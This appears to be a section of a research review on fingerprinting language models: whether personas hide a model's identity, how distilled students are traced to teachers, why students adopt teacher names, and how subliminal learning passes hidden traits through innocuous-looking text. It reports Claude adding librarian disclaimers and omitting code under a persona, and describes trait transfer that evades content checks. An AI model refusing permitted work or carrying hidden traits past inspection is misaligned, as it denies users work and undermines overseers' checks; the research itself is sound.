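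### One-word answers under a persona

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) has the clearest comparison between a model with no system prompt and the same model with a persona, although it covers only one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a villain". Models agree on many of these, but some have unusual favourites. One model might repeatedly answer "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, when most say "lavender".

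Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions, eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, the method gives each candidate *m* a score:

score(*m*) = Σ log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

For each answer from the unknown model, *n* is the number of times the candidate gave that answer to the same question, *N* is the number of times the candidate answered the question, and *V* is the number of different answers from all the models combined, plus one. The method picks the candidate with the highest total. The 0.1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling out a model.

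Suppose *V* is 20 and the unknown model answers "petrichor". A candidate that gave this answer six times out of eight scores log(6.1/10), and one that never gave it scores log(0.1/10), so the answer favours the first candidate by a factor of 61. With 40 different questions asked once each, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

Parikh then tested 14 of the models under two short system prompts: "You are a helpful assistant." and "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." Parikh still used the counts from models with no system prompt, and all 94 models remained candidates.

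| System prompt | 10 questions, twice each | 20 questions, twice each | 31 questions, twice each | 31 questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Helpful assistant | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| Ava | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

Playing a role weakens the fingerprint but clearly doesn't erase it, and collecting more answers makes up for much of the lost accuracy. With 31 questions asked twice, the Ava persona lowers accuracy by 12 points, but the generic system prompt already lowers it by nine, so most of the drop seems to come from having any system prompt. The persona makes more of a difference with 20 questions. The gaps between the two prompts are small for a test of only 14 models, so they may not hold for other models.

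Even in the condition with no system prompt, a hidden prompt may have partly shaped what looks like a model's default voice. Parikh reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and noticed that some requests cost more than they should. Parikh was charged for 1,247 input tokens on a one-line question to Grok 4.7 but only 12 on the same question to GPT-4o, apparently because someone had added a long text before the question to Grok.

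Other methods can be more sensitive to such additions. Parikh cites a study of two statistical tests that check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. When honest providers had added a prompt, the tests wrongly rejected their services 67% and 53% of the time. These tests check for any difference from the reference answers, whereas Parikh's method identifies the right model as long as it matches more closely than the other 93.

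Ava has a name and a friendly manner but no history or tastes. A more detailed persona could directly determine many one-word answers. Asked to name a drink, most models playing a pirate would probably say "rum". If no candidate had given that answer before, it would lower every candidate's score about equally, so the question would not help identify the model. If one candidate often said "rum" in its default voice, the answer would count as evidence for that candidate, whichever model was playing the pirate.

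## Measuring what the persona changes and what the model keeps

Attribution accuracy shows whether a model stays identifiable in a role, but not how much the role changes its writing. To find that out, researchers measure a property of the texts, such as length or how strongly they express a trait. They compare how much that property varies between models with how much it varies between personas.

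The usual method is variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance of the measurements from their overall mean. If every model plays every persona equally often, the variance splits exactly into four parts:

total variance = model + persona + interaction + remainder

The model part of the variation comes from differences between the models' averages, and the persona part from differences between the personas' averages. The interaction part comes from models responding differently to the same persona. The remainder is the variation among texts that one model writes as one persona.

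Suppose two models each write two texts as a librarian and two as a pirate, and the table gives their average number of exclamation marks per 1,000 words.

| | Librarian | Pirate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Model B | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Average | 3 | 15 | 9 |

The two models' averages lie 3 above and 3 below the overall mean of 9, so the model part is 3² = 9. The two personas' averages lie 6 above and 6 below it, so the persona part is 6² = 36. If the two effects added up, model B would average 9 + 3 + 6 = 18 as a pirate. It averages 20, and the other three averages also differ from their predictions by 2, so the interaction is 2² = 4. If the two texts behind each average lie 1 above and 1 below it, the remainder is 1² = 1. The total is 50, of which the persona accounts for 72%, the model for 18%, the interaction for 8% and the remainder for 2%.

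These shares depend on which personas the researchers choose. If the two personas' averages were 36 apart instead of 12, and nothing else changed, the persona part would be 18² = 324 and the model's share would fall from 18% to under 3%. Model B's pirate would still use ten more exclamation marks than model A's, so anyone who knew the persona could tell the two pirates apart every time. A model with a small share therefore isn't necessarily hard to identify.

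The model's influence also depends on which models are compared. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how much of the variance in the comments agents received per post in a simulated social network was due to the model and how much to the persona. With two models in the network, the model accounted for 10.2% of the variance and the persona for 8.6%. The model's share fell to 2.3% when they left out all runs containing GLM-4, and rose to 25.2% when they instead left out those containing Magistral. With four models, the model accounted for 31.7% and the persona for 5.6%. Comments per post measure popularity rather than style, but the two seem to be linked through the text. Once the analysis accounted for word use and post length, knowing the model or the persona added almost nothing.

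### Function words under three personas

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory. For part of the project, they had the models write about the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon under three personas: scientific and neutral, left-leaning, and conservative. These personas were editorial stances rather than characters. For the conservative one, for example, they told the models to emphasise institutional continuity and traditional values.

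The researchers then compared pairs of articles that the same model wrote on the same subject under two different personas, using 30 subjects for each model and topic. In the table, 1 means the two articles match completely on a measure.

| Similarity between personas | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Section headings | 0.02–0.06 | 0.77–0.98 |
| Three-word sequences | 0.04–0.11 | 0.12–0.17 |
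| Function words | 0.96–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |

The personas also changed who the articles mentioned. In articles on civil rights, Malcolm X and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee appeared most often under the left-leaning persona, while Lincoln, Kennedy and Congress appeared most often under the conservative one. In articles on Dutch colonisation, critical words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" averaged 3.5 per 1,000 words under the left-leaning persona and 2.1 under the conservative one. Factual precision varied little across personas, by at most 3.6 percentage points.

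Saeed and Razniewski conclude from the function words that the model's fingerprint is stable and that personas change only content and register. Their measure is cosine similarity, which for two lists of word rates *a* and *b* is

cosine similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

They used a list of 100 function words, but four are enough to show the problem with this argument. Suppose these are the rates per 1,000 words:

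| | the | of | and | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first character | 60 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| Model A, second character | 55 | 28 | 30 | 27 |
| Model B | 50 | 25 | 35 | 30 |

The cosine similarity between model A's two characters is 5,655 / (76.87 × 73.74), or 0.998. Between model A's first character and model B, it is 5,480 / (76.87 × 72.46), or 0.984. The second figure is higher than any in *LLMpedia*, although the texts come from different models. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for function words because the largest rates dominate the calculation, and "the" is very common in almost any English prose.

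A feature can identify a model across personas only if it varies less between one model's personas than between models. Saeed and Razniewski report similarities only for pairs of articles by the same model. Their results show that function-word use changes little with the persona, but they don't show whether it distinguishes GPT-5-mini from Llama. The existing articles would allow that comparison, because both models wrote about some of the same subjects under the same personas.

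It would also help to subtract each word's average rate before comparing texts, so that only departures from that average count. In the example, comparing model A's two characters this way gives 0.62, and comparing its first character with model B gives −0.99. The difference between the models is now easy to see, although having only three texts exaggerates the contrast.

The conclusion may still be right. Modarres and colleagues could identify models from grammar and function words alone, so models differ in how they use them. Roytburg and Ippolito's word profiles provide the comparison between models that *LLMpedia* lacks. However, their word counts left out common function words, so the profiles support a stable fingerprint in general rather than one based on function words.

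Language models share some stable features. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and had them continue in the same style. They scored the results on six dimensions of style, each based on features that tend to occur together. Most models drifted in the same directions, towards a more informational style and more explicit references. Such a habit could persist under every persona and still show only that a machine wrote the text. But the models drifted by different amounts, so the size of the drift might help identify individual models.

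The low phrase overlap in *LLMpedia* also needs a baseline, because two articles written under the same persona can share few three-word sequences if the prompt is reworded. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) includes such a control, though it measures an automated decision instead of the text. Language models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and a system called Jev estimated the probability of each possible remedy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Jev's estimates for two rewrites of a complaint differed by an average of 0.091 when the persona was the same and 0.092 when it was different. Almost all of the apparent effect of changing the persona therefore came from rewording the complaint.

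The same study decomposed the variance among rewrites of one complaint. The rewriting model accounted for about half of it, and persona effects common to both sets of rewrites for about 1.6%. Another 39% was mostly due to paraphrasing, but may include an interaction between persona and rewriting model that the design could not separate from paraphrasing.

### Why trait ratings mostly follow the persona

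Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found almost the reverse. They told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, and also ran each model without a persona. Each model described a typical workday and filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms. Three language models then rated the descriptions on the observer's version of the same questionnaire, without seeing the persona prompt. Scores could range from 0 to 36. In a check on 20 descriptions, the rating models' average scores agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

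| Source of variance | Self-ratings | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the persona prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Remainder | 6.8% | 7.2% |

These figures are compatible with a strong model fingerprint because the questionnaire measured symptom severity, which the prompts specified, rather than how recognisable each model is. If seven actors each play a calm man and then a furious one, ratings of anger will depend almost entirely on the role, but the audience can still recognise each actor's voice. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues treat the persona's large share as confirmation that the prompts worked, and base their claim that personas are stable on the small remainder.

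The model's 2.6% share also understates how differently the models portrayed the personas. Excluding the persona's share, the model accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variation in the observer ratings. The researchers' equation also has no term for the interaction between model and persona, so most of any interaction is counted in the residual.

The average scores suggest that models differed when given the same persona. Observer ratings for the low-symptom persona averaged 0.35, which left little room for models to differ. For the moderate persona, averages ranged from 10.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to at least 18.6 for GPT-5.1. For the high-symptom persona, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 16.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 22.3.

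The models also differed in how well they kept up a persona. In a second experiment, each model talked to a neutral partner for 18 turns. Between the sixth turn and the last, observer ratings for the high-symptom persona fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1, 4.8 for Llama and only 1.6 for Claude. For the moderate persona, GPT-5.1's rating fell by 4.7 points while Gemini's rose by 0.3. The researchers note that the conversations may have drifted away from relevant topics, or that the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Either could explain a general decline, but would not easily explain why ratings fell much more for some models than for others.

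### Two models with the same persona

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for an interaction. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed 12 programming tasks five times under each of four conditions. One condition had no persona, and the other three used detailed biographies of Maya, an engineer who values structure; Ron, a start-up engineer who writes as little as possible; and Linnea, a research librarian. The table gives the average answer length in characters and the share of automated tests the code passed.

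| Persona | Claude, length | GPT, length | Claude, tests passed | GPT, tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,472 | 1,569 | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Maya | 4,026 | 1,516 | 86.9% | 95.7% |
| Ron | 2,427 | 1,180 | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Linnea | 2,794 | 1,429 | 67.1% | 94.5% |

The interaction between model and persona was statistically significant for both length and correctness, but it accounts for a larger share of the variance in correctness. Across the averages in the table, the model accounts for 79% of the variance in length, the persona for 14% and the interaction for 6%. For tests passed, the shares are 41%, 34% and 25%. There is no residual term because the calculation uses averages instead of individual answers.

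Length, for example, changes with the persona but still separates the models. The Ron persona shortened Claude's answers by 30% and GPT-5.5's by 25%. Both models may simply be following Ron's biography, which mentions that his code tends to be short. Claude's shortest average is still well above GPT-5.5's longest.

Linnea's biography didn't mention programming, yet Claude often answered as if she couldn't program. In 55 of 60 answers it included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 answers contained no code. GPT-5.5's 59 complete answers contained no disclaimers or refusals. Salomon and colleagues decided to count disclaimers only after seeing the answers, so the finding is exploratory, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

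The way a model plays a character can therefore identify the model. When Linnea apologises for being a librarian in a programming answer written by either Claude or GPT-5.5, the model is almost certainly Claude. Only a classifier retrained on answers written as Linnea could use this clue, since a model without a persona has no reason to mention being a librarian.

### How different one model's characters sound

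Models also differ in how distinct they keep their characters. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play eight customer personas, including an anxious inquirer, a frustrated complainer and a technophobe, in conversations with five customer-service bots.

The researchers wrote a descriptive prompt and a more specific prompt for each persona. The descriptive prompt listed adjectives, motives and sample phrases. The more specific one set levels for features such as hedging, filler words and capital letters, and added rules to keep the model from sounding like an assistant. The researchers compared the customers' side of the conversations using short character strings. The score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas.

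| Model | Descriptive prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.449 | 0.636 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.483 | 0.593 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403 | 0.426 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.408 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 |

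The score for indistinguishable personas is probably lower than the 0.5 that Konnelly and colleagues assume. With each bot, every persona went through the same five scenarios once. Two conversations by the same persona therefore always involved different scenarios, while two by different personas shared a scenario a fifth of the time. If personas made no difference and shared scenarios always made conversations more alike, the score would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40. Most of the Gemini and Gemma scores are close to this, which suggests that their eight customer personas sounded almost the same. The other models' personas were probably more distinct than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

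Konnelly and colleagues also checked whether each feature followed the specific prompt. They ranked the personas twice, by how much of the feature the prompt requested and by how much the model produced, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Feature | GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
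|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms such as "lol" | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Politeness | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Message length | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Hedging | 0.68 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Filler words | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Words in capitals | 0.49 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Questions | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.09 |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 5 both adjusted their hedging and politeness, but Claude varied its tone much more reliably. Without the specific prompt's rules against sounding like an assistant, GPT-5-mini's score for keeping its personas apart fell from 0.652 to 0.518 on the conversations used for that check.

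The Gemini results need confirmation. It would be surprising if Gemini 3.1 Pro could hardly follow an instruction about message length, because Gemini 3 Pro played the high-symptom persona more strongly than most models in *Stable Personas*, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted the furthest when imitating GPT-4o from examples. A technical fault that kept the persona from reaching the Gemini models would produce a similar pattern. There is some evidence against a complete failure, because human annotators usually preferred one of the two versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning, and they favoured the one with the specific prompt.

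If the differences are real, an investigator could help identify an unknown chatbot by asking it to play eight characters and measuring how much its voice changes between them. Similar voices would point towards Gemini or Gemma, and distinct voices towards Claude. The test would need many conversations, and nobody appears to have tried it.

The prompt sets how polite or hesitant the customer should be, but it leaves the wording to the model. Konnelly and colleagues noticed that models often expressed politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!" and hesitation by putting "um" at the start of a sentence. If models tend to use different stock phrases, a retrained classifier could learn them.

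### Which features shift and which hold

The table sorts the features by how a persona affects them. The last column gives the evidence on whether each feature also helps tell models apart.

| Response to persona | Feature | Evidence | Does it separate models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Three-word sequences | Overlap of 0.04–0.17 between personas (Saeed and Razniewski) | Not tested; rewording alone may explain much of the shift |
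| Shifts | People mentioned and politically loaded words | Different choices under left-leaning and conservative personas (Saeed and Razniewski) | Not tested |
| Shifts | Severity of a trait set by the prompt | Persona explains about 90% of the variance (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues) | Slightly; model explains under 3% |
| Shifts, but the gap between models remains | Length of programming answers | Claude Opus averages more than GPT-5.5 under every persona (Salomon and colleagues) | Yes, for these two models |
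| Holds | Function-word frequencies | Similarity of 0.96–0.98 between personas (Saeed and Razniewski) | Probably, but not tested across personas |
| Holds | Overall profile of words and character strings | Closest match is usually the same model in another persona (Roytburg and Ippolito) | Yes |
| Depends on the model | Section headings | GPT-5-mini changes nearly all of them, Llama few (Saeed and Razniewski) | Yes, if the same subject is available under several personas |
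| Depends on the model | Disclaimers and refusals in character | 55 of 60 answers by Claude Opus contain disclaimers, none by GPT-5.5 (Salomon and colleagues) | Yes, under the librarian persona |
| Depends on the model | Hedging, filler words, acronyms and capitals | Claude and GPT models adjust them, Gemini and Gemma mostly don't (Konnelly and colleagues) | Possibly, if the Gemini result holds up |
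| Depends on the model | Fading of a character during a conversation | Drop of 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues) | Possibly, in long conversations |

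## Training other models on imitated or restyled text

Fine-tuning a second model on a text and checking which habits it acquires can reveal traces of the text's source that a classifier misses, because a classifier detects only the patterns it has learned. Researchers call the model that wrote the text the teacher and the model trained on it the student. Suppose Gemini writes 1,000 answers in Claude's style, and a student trained on them calls itself Gemini more often than a student trained on Claude's own answers does. The imitations then contained some trace of Gemini, even if every classifier attributed them to Claude. If the two students don't differ, the imitations may still contain a trace that the student failed to pick up.

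### Fingerprints acquired from training text

Sun and colleagues used this design to test whether a model can acquire its fingerprint from another model. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues, written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. In a second test, they fine-tuned two copies of the base model Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers from the chat version of Llama 3.1 and the other on answers from the chat version of Gemma 2. A classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

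After correction for chance, accuracy in telling apart two networks with the same teacher fell from 93% to 20%, while accuracy in telling apart two copies of one network with different teachers was 98%. The teacher's text evidently mattered far more than the network trained on it. This may hold mainly for chat answers, because base models already have fingerprints, and fine-tuning on dialogues may hide these without erasing them. One way to check would be to have the Llama and Gemma students continue a web page, as base models do.

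Some differences remain even when models train on identical text. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained small base models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, changing one setting at a time. They then fine-tuned some of these models on the same set of instructions. The first row of the table covers six public models from different developers, for comparison.

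| What differs between the models | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text and nearly everything else | 16.7% | 85.0% | 82% |
| Number of parameters | 33.3% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 33.3% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Starting weights and order of the text | 33.3% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Starting weights only | 33.3% | 39.9% | 10% |
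| Order of the text in fine-tuning only | 33.3% | 40.3% | 10% |

For comparison, Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 22%, after correction, on one model at five temperatures. Changing the learning rate, or changing both the starting weights and the order of the text, had a similar effect. The last two changes in the table had about half the effect. Models that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of the text, became harder to tell apart when Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens.

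These results bear on whether a fingerprint belongs to the network or to the assistant character that a chat model normally plays. The Llama and Gemma students did not stay easy to separate, so the fingerprint does not come mainly from the network's design or starting weights. Most of it is learned from text, and a developer can replace much of it by training on different text. This doesn't mean it belongs to the assistant character. Base models have no such character and are still identifiable, and Roytburg and Ippolito's models stayed identifiable when they played other characters. It is untested whether a student trained on ChatGPT's ordinary answers would also play a pirate the way ChatGPT does.

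### Tracing a teacher after further training

Companies often distil models by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, which some providers forbid. Several researchers have therefore tried to identify the teacher from the student's text. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that students copy their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb. Overlap in words was an unreliable guide to the teacher.

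Grammatical habits can outlast later training as well. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, along with 12 public models that other groups had made from those two by further training. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five. It averages the counts for each possible teacher into a profile and discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between the candidates. For each candidate, it then computes

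score = (student's distance from the profile − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those distances

and picks the candidate with the lowest score. Subtracting the average prevents a candidate from winning merely because its prose resembles everyone's.

SCOUT named R1 for all 12 descendants on each of four sets of prompts, two mathematical and two conversational. Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier named it for nine of the 12 on each mathematical set but only one on each conversational set. SCOUT's perfect score comes from a limited test, because all 12 models descend from the same two parents, two of them were later trained on more of R1's answers, and R1 was the right answer every time. SCOUT was tested on only two models for which R1 was the wrong answer, the two that DeepSeek had started from, and it correctly rejected R1 for both. Jang and colleagues also followed models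 through training and saw the teacher's patterns appear during distillation and remain through later reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards instead of example texts.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had more trouble naming a teacher from the student alone. They measured how probable the student found each candidate's text, but this favoured text that is easy to predict for any model. It picked the right teacher out of four for 28.6% of the students taught by Llama 3.3 70B and for none of those with the other two teachers. The method worked once they subtracted the score that an earlier version of the student gave the same text:

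score = log *p*(text | student) − log *p*(text | earlier version)

With this correction, it was right for all 19 students. Both teams had to correct for how ordinary a candidate's text is. Rawat and colleagues used an earlier version of the student to do this, and Jang and colleagues used the other candidates. An outsider may not have a version of the student from before the distillation. When Jang and colleagues tried Rawat and colleagues' method with an earlier version from after the distillation, it identified R1 for only three of the 12 descendants on mathematical prompts.

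### Students that take their teacher's name

An experiment posted online in 2026 tested whether a model fine-tuned on another model's answers also takes on that model's identity. The researchers took 1,000 everyday requests from the No Robots collection, which the imitation experiment also used, and gathered answers from teacher models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed every item that mentioned AI, a model or a company, fine-tuned open models on each teacher's remaining answers, and asked them 22 questions about who they were, eight times each. As a control, they trained other copies on the answers people had written.

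Many student models identified themselves as the teacher model whose answers they were trained on. The base model OLMo-3 32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of its replies after training on human answers and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. It called itself GPT in 45.5% of its replies after training on human answers and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.5 had little effect on how it identified itself.

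The researchers suspect that the students had learned to associate a chatbot's prose with its name before the experiment began. Recent models train on web text that contains many conversations with chatbots, often labelled with the chatbot's name. A base model can learn from these what Claude's prose looks like and that its author is called Claude. Fine-tuning on such prose would then also make the model more likely to call itself Claude. Two further results fit this explanation. Among nine base models, the effect was larger in those with more recent training text, and Pythia, an older model, showed no clear increase in claims to be GPT. Students also tended to name an older, better-known model from the teacher's family instead of the teacher.

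To test whether style caused the effect, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers as "caveman" speech and remove the formatting. A sentence such as "Regular watering helps the roots grow" might become "Water good. Root grow big." They used the rewritten answers to train the three chat models that had shown the largest effect. In two of them, the effect nearly disappeared. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, claims to be Claude fell from 66 points above the control with the original answers to 28 points above it with the caveman version.

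This result is compatible with the finding that a classifier can usually identify the source of a paraphrase. Those classifiers were retrained on paraphrases, while the students had never seen caveman speech labelled as Claude's. A student is more like a classifier that wasn't retrained, because it learned what Claude sounds like from ordinary text. The loss of the name therefore doesn't show that the caveman answers contained no trace of Claude.

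The test also changed formatting, vocabulary and grammar all at once, and a student that has learned to talk like a caveman may be less likely to present itself as a commercial chatbot. DeepSeek-V3.1's remaining 28 points suggest that the content of the answers, such as which ideas Claude included, can also lead the student to use the name.

Student models didn't necessarily adopt the teacher's opinions along with its name. After training on Claude's answers, the largest Qwen3.5 model called itself Claude in 40.3% of replies, compared with 4.0% in the control. When asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five answers, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 hedged every time.

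### Students of imitating teachers

In that experiment, each teacher wrote in its own style. The imitation experiment separated style from identity by training students on answers in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitated one another, either by name or from examples. Three students (DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3.5 base model) were fine-tuned separately on each of the 12 sets of imitations, producing 36 models.

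The researchers compared each student with one trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers:

| Change due to the teacher's imitation | Average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Classifier score for the imitated model, teachers' answers | +13.7 |
| Classifier score for the imitated model, students' answers | +10.6 |
| Students' claims to be the imitated model | +0.3 |
| Students' claims to be the teacher | +0.6 |

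The students were scored on 100 new requests that didn't ask for imitation, so the altered style had become part of how they ordinarily wrote. Their style shifted about three quarters as far as their teachers' had, and it shifted further in students whose teachers imitated more convincingly. But the students hardly ever called themselves by the imitated model's name. The 95% confidence interval for the change in how often they did so is −1.6 to 2.2 points.

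For about a third of the students, training on imitations could hardly have increased how often they gave the imitated model's name, because training on genuine answers didn't increase it much either. Genuine Claude and Gemini answers had little effect on the name GPT-OSS gave, and genuine GPT-4o answers made Qwen call itself GPT 25 points less often. Leaving these students out would not change the conclusion much. If their contribution was zero, the average for the others is still only about 0.4 points.

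A larger figure from the experiment needs more caution. Students trained on a teacher's imitations claimed to belong to the teacher's family 17.7 percentage points more often than students trained on human answers, but some of that tendency probably predates the fine-tuning. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek already identified strongly as themselves, and training on human answers suppressed this more than training on a model's answers did. If GPT-OSS calls itself GPT after training on GPT-4o's imitation of Claude, it may just be identifying as it did before.

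DeepSeek was an exception. After training on Gemini's imitations of Claude, it claimed to be Claude more often and Gemini less often. The change in claims to be Claude, minus the change in claims to be Gemini, was 28.4 points when the imitation prompt had named Claude and 15.9 when it had given examples. DeepSeek's writing moved towards Claude's by 11.0 and 15.6 points respectively. Naming Claude in the prompt had the larger effect on DeepSeek's claimed identity despite changing its style less, which is hard to explain if the name it gives depends only on the style that the classifier measures.

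### What could carry the name

The researchers suggest that a subtler fingerprint of the teacher may survive the imitation and determine which name the student gives. They did not find such a signal, and they note that it could equally lie in the content of the answers. A hidden signal may not be needed to explain the names, because the imitations were incomplete and the classifier still gave the teacher the highest score for 35 of the 36 students. For example, a student whose prose is mostly like Gemini's and a little like Claude's might call itself Gemini.

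If incomplete imitation were the whole explanation, better imitations should do more to change which model the students claim to be. The researchers repeated the strongest case, Gemini imitating GPT-4o from examples, with two more training runs per student. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT-4o's, but their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. This counts only weakly against incomplete imitation as the whole explanation, because GPT was the name Qwen avoided even after training on genuine GPT-4o answers.

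Another explanation relies on the associations a model learns in pre-training, its initial training on a very large body of text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that pre-training teaches a model to simulate the many speakers in its training text, because knowing a speaker's traits makes the next words easier to predict. Under this hypothesis, later training assembles the assistant from fragments of those speakers. If so, fine-tuning might change the assistant's tone and organisation without changing which name the model associates with a certain kind of text. The teacher's fingerprint could still survive, since the student has to recognise something in the answers and have learned which name goes with it.

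A third possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained dolphin-related words, then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher without that instruction. The effect was 18.1 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. Checking the content of the paraphrases would not have revealed the teacher's preference in either case.

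Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, which is a problem for this explanation because the effect is usually much weaker between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million sequences of numbers. A student built on the same Qwen model then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo taught small models to prefer an animal and had them generate numbers for student models. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of the students had a stronger preference for the animal than every control. When one came from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, 14% did, and the typical increase among those was 2.5 points.

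In the imitation experiment, no teacher was known to share a base model with its students, and each student trained on only 1,000 answers. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but it can't be ruled out, because earlier studies cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that ordinary prose carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do.

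Tang and colleagues also showed that a hidden signal can be simple. They replaced every number in the training sequences with a random one, preserving only how often each number had occurred at the start of the teacher's sequences. In the Pythia models, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained. A difference in frequencies can therefore affect a student even when no individual text looks unusual. Word frequencies in an imitation might have a similar effect, but nobody has shown this.

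Pythia could help separate these explanations. Its pre-training text contains hardly any conversations with modern chatbots, so researchers could add labelled samples of Claude's and Gemini's prose and then train Pythia on Gemini's imitations of Claude. If Pythia called itself Gemini, they could remove features from the imitations one at a time until it stopped. The existing experiments are too small for such fine distinctions. The first ran each combination of teacher and student once, and the second ran most combinations once and covered only three families of teacher.

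### Why a model's stated name is weak evidence

Both experiments measured what the student models said when asked who they were, and the researchers warn against treating the answers as evidence of a stable identity. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models from other companies which version of Claude they were. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest often accepted the premise instead of correcting it, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made similar errors.

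Models also give wrong names in response to neutral questions. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that, of 102 models tested without a system prompt, more than a third called themselves another company's model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its replies and Kimi K2.5 in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in response to one question and a DeepSeek model in response to another. These answers don't show that Anthropic trained Claude on both. Models that name the wrong developer mostly choose a famous one. In *STEMMA* (2026), the usual answers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

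A developer can also change the name a model gives itself without changing much else. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* found that Kimi K3, asked directly with no system prompt, called itself Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July 2026. Three days later it called itself Kimi every time, probably because its developer, Moonshot AI, had corrected the service. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and the earlier results are consistent with that accusation. But a model could also pick up the name from chatbot conversations on the web. The name's disappearance is not evidence against the accusation either.

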